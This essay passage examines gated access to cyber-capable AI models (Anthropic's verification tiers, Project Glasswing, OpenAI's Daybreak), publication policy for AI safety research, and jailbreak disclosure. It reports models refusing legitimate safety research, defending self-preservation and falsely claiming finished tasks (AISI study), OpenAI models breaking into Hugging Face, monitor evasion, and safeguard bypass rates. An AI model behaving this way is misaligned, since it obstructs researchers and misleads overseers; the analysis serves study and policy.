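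Access to the model would go to defenders based on how much depends on them and how safely they can handle its capabilities. These criteria can conflict, since a small water company may be critical but badly secured. One solution is for a trusted operator to run the model and test other organisations' systems for them. The water company then receives a list of its weaknesses without using the model.

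### From application to withdrawal

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and letting users unlock a category of knowledge by verifying their identity or credentials. An identity check, which costs under $2 per user, might unlock moderately sensitive laboratory methods, while the question about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. This would also hinder attackers who split a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, because they would still need the credential however they worded their questions.

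According to the proposal, even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% of queries. But as with refusals, most of the burden would fall on the few people who work on pathogens.

Anthropic has built something similar for computer security. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Application. Anyone with a paid plan can apply and describe their security work, but individuals can get only the lowest of three tiers.
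2. Verification. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the second tier, a testing firm needs evidence that outsiders can check, such as a public credit for finding a flaw.
3. Unlocking. The classifiers block less of the user's security work. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.
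4. Logging. Anthropic keeps records of use and has people review the requests that its automated systems flag. Some organisations have an exemption from having their data kept.
5. Withdrawal. Anthropic can narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | No default limit | Two days |
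| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 | None |

The first two tiers differ greatly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. In the Defense tier, they blocked 46. In the Red Team tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. On tasks like these, protection against a Red Team user therefore depends almost entirely on the identity checks, the logs and the threat of losing access.

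OpenAI runs a comparable programme with different levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates these levels with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit demonstrating the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit but would not try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, wrote the exploit and tried it on a live target. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, so the levels differed more in what the model was allowed to do than in its skill.

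OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models with adapted safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. The newest, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a few approved customers can use it at first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This restrains the model as well as the user, which seems sensible after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

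Under OpenAI's terms, customers may not share or sell their access and must report any suspected misuse, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. The company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

Neither programme helps the biologists whose requests the models refuse. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in every tier of its programme, so a verified security researcher who asks about a biological virus faces the same restrictions as anyone else.

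### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of selective access so far. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026, saying that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the carefully checked operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

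Anthropic withheld the model because the company had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model first. It expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to start before then.

Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. A week later, OpenAI took a less restrictive approach with its own security model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to make such tools widely available while keeping attackers out.

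By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results:

| Open-source flaws, April to May 2026 | Number |
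|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High- or critical-severity flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

The model was therefore much better at recognising a flaw than at judging how serious it was. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get, some had probably issued patches without a public notice, and many had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

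Companies fixing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. This suggests that the limit is the number of people with the time and authority to change the code.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied, without giving evidence, that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic can't publish unpatched flaws without endangering users, but as a result outsiders can't check most of its figures, and the company benefits if people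 believe them.

Anthropic widened access quickly. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations on 2 June, in more than 15 countries and including power, water and healthcare providers. In October Anthropic opened its three tiers and included a newer Mythos model in all of them. So within six months of withholding Mythos Preview from the public, it was offering a successor to individuals who could prove their identity, though it still blocked most offensive work.

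By then Anthropic was reporting that its partners had found 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its open-source scanning had found another 5,500 up to October. The first figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

The record of repairs in open-source software is much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which on 2 November listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Only 15 of the fixes were new since early September. VulnCheck calls this "a staggering failure", but comparing fixes with all findings is a little unfair because many findings are suspicions that nobody has checked. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,500 verified flaws. The ledger may be missing some fixes, since VulnCheck also counted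 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Even if all 442 were repaired open-source flaws, the share would be only 8%.

The 90-day window no longer explains this, because it ended in August for flaws reported in May. Overloaded maintainers are a better explanation, and poor reports may add to their work. Anthropic now offers a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from the service and confirmed six, all of low severity.

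The ledger also listed 1,670 duplicates in November, up from two in September. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase. But VulnCheck attributes it to other people finding the flaws while the reports wait, which fits the faster rediscovery that Samba's developers have seen.

### Adding selective access to the model

In the earlier model of a single finding, withholding it led to expected harm of pH and publishing it to (1 − eu)H. Selective access is a third policy. Let l be the chance that attackers who would otherwise lack the knowledge get it from the trusted group. Let v be the share of potential victims whom the trusted group reaches with a fix in time. Attackers then have the knowledge with probability p + l(1 − p), and the expected harm is

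(p + l(1 − p))(1 − ev)H.

The table uses the same invented values of p, e and u as before.

| | l | v | Harm if withheld | Harm if published | Harm with selective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40H | 0.24H | 0.20H |
| Pathogen | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10H | 0.70H | 0.14H |

Selective access is the best policy for the software flaw, even though it reaches fewer people than publication. Publishing would become better than selective access only if the chance of a leak exceeded 0.26, and withholding only if it exceeded 0.88.

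For the pathogen, selective access is much safer than publication but worse than secrecy. Under secrecy, attackers have only a 0.1 chance of getting the knowledge. A 0.1 chance of a leak nearly doubles that, and a mediocre treatment that reaches 40% of people doesn't make up for the added risk. Selective access would be better than secrecy only if the chance of a leak were below about 0.035. A few vaccine researchers in a secure laboratory might keep it that low, but a programme with thousands of verified users probably could not.

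The best policy also changes as attackers learn more. With the other numbers fixed, selective access is best for the software flaw when p is between 0.07 and 0.51. Below that range it's better to tell nobody, and above it it's better to tell everybody. For the pathogen, selective access is best when p is between 0.24 and 0.91.

### Leaks and stolen accounts

A leak becomes more likely as more organisations get access. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. In the software example, a group of 50 would have to protect at least 46% of potential victims for selective access to remain better than publishing. The minimum rises to 56% for a group of 200 and 73% for a group of 1,000.

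It therefore makes sense to start with organisations that each protect many people. Anthropic apparently did this in June, when it estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Later members will usually protect fewer people but may be just as likely to leak.

The formula treats every leak as total, which is too pessimistic for a stolen account. The thief can use the model only until the provider notices, and both companies try to shorten that time. Anthropic makes users in the Defense tier replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys. Theft of the model's parameters would be much worse, because nobody could take them back.

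Attackers may not need to steal the model. If Anthropic and its partners have verified many thousands of flaws and maintainers have fixed only some of them, the lists of unfixed flaws are very valuable to attackers. The EternalBlue leak shows that even an intelligence agency can lose such secrets. This is a reason to give maintainers the help they need to fix the flaws, and perhaps to search for new ones more slowly until they catch up.

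Verified users may also be attackers. Logs help, but a penetration tester's ordinary work looks like an attack, so a person reviewing the logs has much the same difficulty telling them apart as the filter did, though the reviewer at least knows the user's name and which systems the user is supposed to be testing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* treats simple identity checks mainly as a way to deter misuse and investigate it afterwards, as Mill did with his register of poison sales. Like Mill's register, these checks will not deter someone who uses a stolen identity or lives beyond the reach of the police. They also create a record of what named people asked, which a hacker or government could abuse.

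### Who gets left out

Large companies find it easiest to qualify. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without an accreditation or a recent public credit must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers and evidence of recent work. It must also attest to security measures such as background checks and organisation-controlled devices. These requirements are reasonable for a tool that writes exploits, but many competent teams will fail them. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier.

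*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that selective access protects companies that can afford compliance while volunteers receive the flood of reports. The Glasswing figures support the claim about volunteers. The claim about companies is less true than it was in April, because maintainers can now apply for the Defense tier as individuals and both AI companies subsidise some defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits. These credits pay for computing, but an overloaded volunteer mainly needs time or another person to review patches.

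Defenders in some countries may not qualify however careful they are. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers the legal environment an applicant works in, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. It may therefore refuse a university in an authoritarian country because of what the government there might do. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some countries also don't issue certificates that a provider recognises. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* suggests that providers approve people there manually until they work out something better with regional authorities.

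Giving only some defenders access can increase the harm to the rest, because attackers can move to the weakest targets. If large banks repair their systems and small hospitals don't, criminals may attack more hospitals. The formula leaves this out because it treats the harm to unprotected victims as the same whether or not others are protected. Selective access can still be worthwhile if the trusted group fixes software that hospitals use too, which is a good reason to favour software makers over organisations that would protect only themselves.

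Selective access also lets an AI developer favour its customers and allies. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, and O'Shei names both among the early users of GPT-6 Cyber. There are good security reasons to include them, because their products protect many other organisations. But early access also gives them a commercial advantage over smaller competitors, and the developer that chooses who gets access also sells the model.

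The rules on products create a similar conflict. A security firm needs separate approval before using its access to serve customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. These rules prevent firms from reselling a dangerous capability to strangers. They also restrict firms that might compete with Claude Security, Anthropic's own code-scanning tool. This doesn't prove favouritism, but published criteria and an outside check on refusals would make any favouritism easier to detect. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large projects like Glasswing.

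### How long the head start lasts

A developer can keep its own model from attackers, but not the open-weight models that follow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On 16 October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood in March or April. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has changed since July.

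The head start that began with Mythos Preview in April would have run out in October or November, by Epoch AI's measure. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Test scores are only a rough guide to what attackers can do, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox cost only about $1,000 each.

Safeguards on the leading models don't carry over to their open-weight successors. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the previous version of the GLM model, refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks.

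Six or seven months is long enough to fix a browser, since Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks and most browsers update themselves. That is probably too short for many company networks, where a patch might have to come out in the first few weeks to reach nearly all machines in time. For much open-source software, the time has evidently been too short already. Even if the true number of fixes were ten times the number recorded in Anthropic's ledger, it would be well under half of the 5,500 verified flaws.

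Defenders don't have to fix everything, though. A few months may be enough to repair the most widely used programs and the flaws that are easiest to exploit, if people can agree which those are. Each new closed model also gives defenders another head start. Attackers might have an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber by about May or June 2027, but defenders will begin that head start with most of the flaws from the previous one still unrepaired.

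Open-weight models also help the defenders that selective access leaves out. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in them, but also notes that users can run them privately and that no provider can shut them down. Hugging Face's staff depended on this. Users of a hosted model, even verified ones, can lose access overnight, as all of Fable 5's users did during the export order in June.

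### A head start or wide release

Saxe, who would release strong closed models widely, thinks the spread of these capabilities can't be stopped, because that would take more cooperation than the US and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. This is a good objection to a permanent restriction, but a six-month head start for defenders needs much less cooperation, because the few leading companies can provide it by delaying wide release.

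He also points out that attackers usually get in through exposed administrator pages, missing login protections and software with known flaws. If so, withholding a model that finds new flaws prevents less harm than its developer thinks. Excluded defenders also lose less, because a small hospital would gain more from installing old updates than from finding new flaws, and public models can already help with the updates.

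Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. Saxe could take this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. A supporter of Glasswing could reply that software makers patched the flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. We can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody released an equally capable model to everyone in April for comparison.

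The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Saxe wants monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse, and Anthropic now aims to approve individual defenders within two days. They still disagree about whether people should be able to write exploits with the best models before anyone has checked who they are. Careful attackers will probably avoid monitored services, but a provider that relies on monitoring has to catch careless ones before they do much damage. In June, Anthropic knew of no developer with safeguards good enough to do that.

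The software example supports giving trusted defenders a head start with a new model if it is well ahead of anything attackers can download and those defenders can protect at least half of the people at risk. The advantage shrinks every month. Once attackers probably have the same capability, the identity check mostly delays defenders, and the developer should drop it for all but the most dangerous uses.

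## What should AI safety researchers publish, and what access do they need?

AI safety researchers study how AI models fail and how to prevent it, and some of what they learn is dangerous knowledge. When researchers show that a model's safeguards can fail, attackers can learn this too, and perhaps how to make them fail. Some teams train a small model to deceive people so they can practise catching it, and their training data would help anyone who wanted a deceptive model. Even a harmless test can lose its value once it is public, because later models may learn about it from their training text and behave well only when they recognise it.

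Another worry is that understanding models better can help people build stronger ones. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly hoping to make AI follow human wishes. The method later helped turn text generators into products such as ChatGPT, which attracted enormous investment in more capable models.

Withholding makes more sense for flaws than for insights that make models more capable. A developer can often repair a weak safeguard, which gives the researcher an obvious time to release the details. Publishing a capability insight may never become safe, because nobody can patch it.

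### From GPT-2 to publication policies

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which let it compare versions of the model along the way. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions. The average rating was 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model with 1.5 billion. The full model's text was thus only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million version, which was already public. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

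The surge in machine-written disinformation that OpenAI had feared did not follow. In May 2024 the company reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its later, much stronger models, apparently without gaining much of an audience by doing so. This suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger in 2019, though the report could include only misuse that somebody had detected. Because of the delay, other researchers went nine months without the full model, which seems a fairly small loss given how little anyone knew about the risk.

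Hagendorff used GPT-2 as an example to argue that machine learning needs publication limits like those in biology and nuclear physics. Hagendorff assumes that some people will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible, and therefore proposes that researchers rate a finding by how much harm it could do, how soon, how hard it is to obtain, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others would notice the misuse. These ratings cover the danger of a finding but not what defenders would lose if it stayed secret.

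The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on the theory of controlling very capable AI, went further. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares feared that a deeper understanding of intelligence would speed up AI development as well as make it safer. The policy also let researchers follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to share. Two years later, the institute said that its main line of private research had largely failed. Because the work was private, outsiders had little chance to point out mistakes along the way, and other researchers can't learn much from the failure.

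Soares similarly argued in 2023 that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might become dangerous if it went well. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought the decision to publish should depend on the particular work. They would publish widely whatever mainly helps safety, but first show a few trusted people any work that could greatly advance capabilities. Their concern had some basis, since H3's designers had tested this new type of language model on simple tasks taken from interpretability research. But nobody knows how much this sped up AI development. The largest AI companies also have interpretability teams, so academics who withhold their work may mostly be keeping it from other academics.

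### What withholding costs

People can't check a result they haven't seen, and safety researchers don't seem to check each other's work often even when it is public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its main claim.

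This is weak evidence, because one person assessed only ten papers, and usually nobody has had time to replicate a new paper. Navaie also scored eight well-known papers and says independent verification was near zero in every group, but three of the four groups averaged 0.75 or 1 out of 2. Independent verification may therefore be less rare than Navaie thinks, but it would still become rarer if researchers withheld the code and data it requires.

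Secrecy also makes people repeat work. A team that doesn't know a defence has already failed may spend a year building it again. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who are unsure what they may release often tell only close contacts. The evidence is informal conversations with colleagues, but the behaviour is what one would expect when the rules are unclear.

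Finally, a company can use safety as an excuse to hide something embarrassing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the confidentiality agreements in company reporting programmes protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. For example, Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Anthropic has a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. After a fix, however, a general description would help attackers much less, and customers and governments could learn from it how well the safeguards had held.

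Anthropic could reply that a jailbreak it has fixed may still work on other companies' models. That is a reason to warn those companies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may do so.

### A disclosure ladder and a review committee

Navaie proposes a code for safety research under which openness is the default and researchers have to justify each exception. The code separates the evidence for a claim from the capability behind it. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. Navaie's "disclosure ladder" has four levels:

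- L0, public. The researchers release their code, data, tests and overall results.
- L1, public with redactions. They leave out the prompts, model parameters or attack details that would give readers a dangerous capability, and record why.
- L2, controlled access. They share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders who try to replicate or break the result.
- L3, delayed release. They announce that the material exists and why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen.

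L3 works only if the announcement is itself safe, which Google's experience with its quantum circuits puts in doubt.

The amount of checking a claim needs depends on how people will use it. Someone exploring an early idea only has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest. A claim that a company will use to justify deploying a model has to meet all eight of the code's principles, including independent verification.

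Researchers who want to withhold material need approval from a review committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. A company can substitute its own safety team for the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer if it claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. The committee completes and signs a five-part template, and a missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the kinds of material withheld, the disclosure level, the review date and the members' names. Anyone can challenge the decision, which then goes to a new committee where at least half the members haven't worked on the case.

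An invented case shows how the template might work. Several companies use AI monitors, models that watch other AI agents and flag harmful actions. A university team finds that one type, which normally misses 2% of harmful actions, misses 30% during a certain kind of task. The team knows of three companies that use this type.

| Part of the template | What the committee might write |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer could use tasks of this kind to get an agent to do something the company forbids. |
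| Plausibility and size of harm | Someone will probably try it, since it takes little skill. The harm is limited to what the agents have permission to do, mostly stealing or damaging files. |
| Possible mitigations | The team can leave out the kind of task and the test cases. The companies can retrain their monitors in about two months. |
| Disclosure level | L1 for the paper, which gives both miss rates. L2 for the test cases, which go to the three companies and two teams of replicators. |
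| Review | When all three companies have retrained their monitors, or after 90 days if that comes sooner. |

The restriction looks reasonable. Customers mainly need to know that the monitor can miss 30% of harmful actions, and an attacker can't do much with that figure without knowing the kind of task. The 90-day limit follows coordinated disclosure in software and keeps a slow company from delaying the paper's details indefinitely.

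But the template leaves out two important questions: what harm would withholding do, and what can attackers already do? If a fourth company uses the same monitor without the team's knowledge, its staff will learn of the problem from the paper but won't have the test cases they need to repair the monitor. A committee that has thought only about attackers could easily forget to give them a way to request those test cases.

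Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts better for existing capabilities. It considers how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

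The template also works better for flaws than for insights, because there is no fix to wait for before publishing an insight. If the team had instead discovered a cheaper way to train powerful models, a committee could set a date to review the restriction on publishing it, but might renew the restriction every time.

Navaie admits that a laboratory adopting the code alone would take on burdens its competitors avoid, and suggests that journals, funders and regulators require it. One proposal is for funders to reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute important claims. But each committee can bind only its own team. If several teams make the same discovery, the least cautious may publish it even if the others decide not to, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

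### Safe harbour for outside researchers

A publication policy does little for researchers who aren't allowed to test the models. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, including tests of jailbreaks, and let companies close accounts without giving a reason. The team knew of researchers who had lost access at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem.

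Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith, avoid harming users, report what they find promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period. American companies could otherwise sue under laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. Under a technical safe harbour, a company would try not to penalise accounts used for such research and would offer an independent appeal if it did.

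The main difficulty is that attackers can claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because it depends on what people did, which a court can examine later. Calling a jailbreak research wouldn't protect an attacker who sold it. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder, since the company has to decide while the suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Access would still be selective, but the company wouldn't pick its own critics, as long as it didn't choose all the institutions that vouch for them.

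Besides permission to test a model, some studies require access to its internal calculations, the version from before its safety training, or a copy that won't change during the experiment. Developers rarely provide these for closed models. Researchers can get much of this from open-weight models, and nobody can suspend their access, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

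### Reporting flaws in AI systems

In 2025 Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a fuller system for reporting AI flaws. It would have a standard report form and company programmes that accept safety problems as well as security ones. A central body would pass each report to every developer affected, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their system, FLARE-AI, requires only six answers and prepares one report for all the recipients. When they released it in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

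Researchers have more protection in late 2026 than they had in 2024, but most of it is voluntary. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for others, published standard safe harbour terms for AI testing, but these help only where a developer adopts them. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. That policy may not cover someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, because such testing may not involve computer security.

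The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June, would set up a national programme for reporting AI flaws. It would also support common definitions and a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Reporting would remain voluntary.

The companies' own programmes vary widely. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of ways to abuse its products. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily searchable information. This is a sensible use of the marginal harm test. OpenAI has a separate programme for biological jailbreaks, and its members have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

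Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 much more openly than biological ones. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is agreed, though Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the cyber reporting programme after the US government's action against Fable 5. Another possible reason is that the output of a biological jailbreak stays dangerous after Anthropic fixes the model. This would justify keeping the output secret permanently, but not concealing that the jailbreak existed.

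In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper has been frustrated by this process and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models, so they aren't neutral. Still, if a developer doesn't answer such a report, researchers have little reason to send the next one privately.

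### When models refuse to help with safety research

Researchers also use AI models as assistants, and some models have refused to do safety work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated research jobs at an AI company to test whether the models would sabotage the work. The researchers found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

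The purpose of the research mattered most. The two models refused far more often when the aim was, for example, to make a model less inclined to preserve itself than when it was to make one better at mathematics. It made no overall difference whether the research would change the model itself or a different one. The models sometimes defended the behaviour that the researchers wanted to reduce, and sometimes said that an AI system should not help train itself or alter important systems without human approval. Many safety researchers would welcome the second objection, but a model that refuses to help study self-preservation obstructs work that might reveal a problem with that model.

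Real researchers probably meet fewer refusals than these tests produced. Souly and colleagues chose safety topics that had provoked unusual behaviour in earlier versions, and the AI model running the tests had instructions to convince the model being tested that the task was against its interests. Without those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused ordinary research tasks less often, but the Opus model refused them slightly more often.

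Refusals also happened in the institute's own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text describing the test scenarios. On another project, it helped only after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important, and the Opus model still refused after reading the explanation. When the models worked alone in the simulations, both often reported finishing tasks they hadn't attempted. These false reports are worse than open refusals because a researcher may not notice them. Campbell and colleagues had the same worry about AI agents that defend computer systems.

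A smaller test from 2025, *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful requests as harmless ones, three times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often when the prompt included the phrase "for AI safety research". Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave poor or incomplete answers. Models also refused the students in the cyber defence competition more often when the students said they were authorised. This test and the institute's used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither measured how often the models researchers use now refuse.

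### Why companies limit access

Companies often can't tell a researcher testing a safeguard from an attacker trying to defeat it, which is a serious reason for caution here, as with other dual-use requests. Anthropic gave a similar reason for blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew were trustworthy.

Publication can also make a jailbreak more dangerous. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for how easily attackers could find it, while a public one gets the highest score. Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, a slow repair is a reason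 for a longer deadline, and the company still needs to hear about the flaw.

Some of the developers' motives have less to do with safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a written record of a reported danger could help someone sue the developer later, so the developer may prefer not to acknowledge the danger. Developers themselves also grade the reports, and they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing.

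The danger of misuse justifies checking who researchers are and keeping the details of a jailbreak secret until the developer has had time to fix it. It doesn't justify closing a researcher's account without allowing an appeal, or permanently banning a general description of a flaw that no longer affects any model.

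## Who should be trusted to decide?

A review committee binds only its own team, so when several teams make the same dangerous discovery, the least cautious one decides whether it gets out. Handing the decision to a journal, a company or a government might avoid this, but not all of them would understand the finding, and some would gain from a particular decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten research groups independently discover the same dangerous method, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Every group wants what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one group releases the method is 65%. In general, if each of N groups has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that somebody releases is

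1 − (1 − p)^N.

When ten researchers can each decide alone to release a dangerous method, the most optimistic one determines whether it gets out, even if the average of their estimates of its value is quite accurate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this with an auction, where the winner is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless, so recruiting researchers with better motives wouldn't help much.

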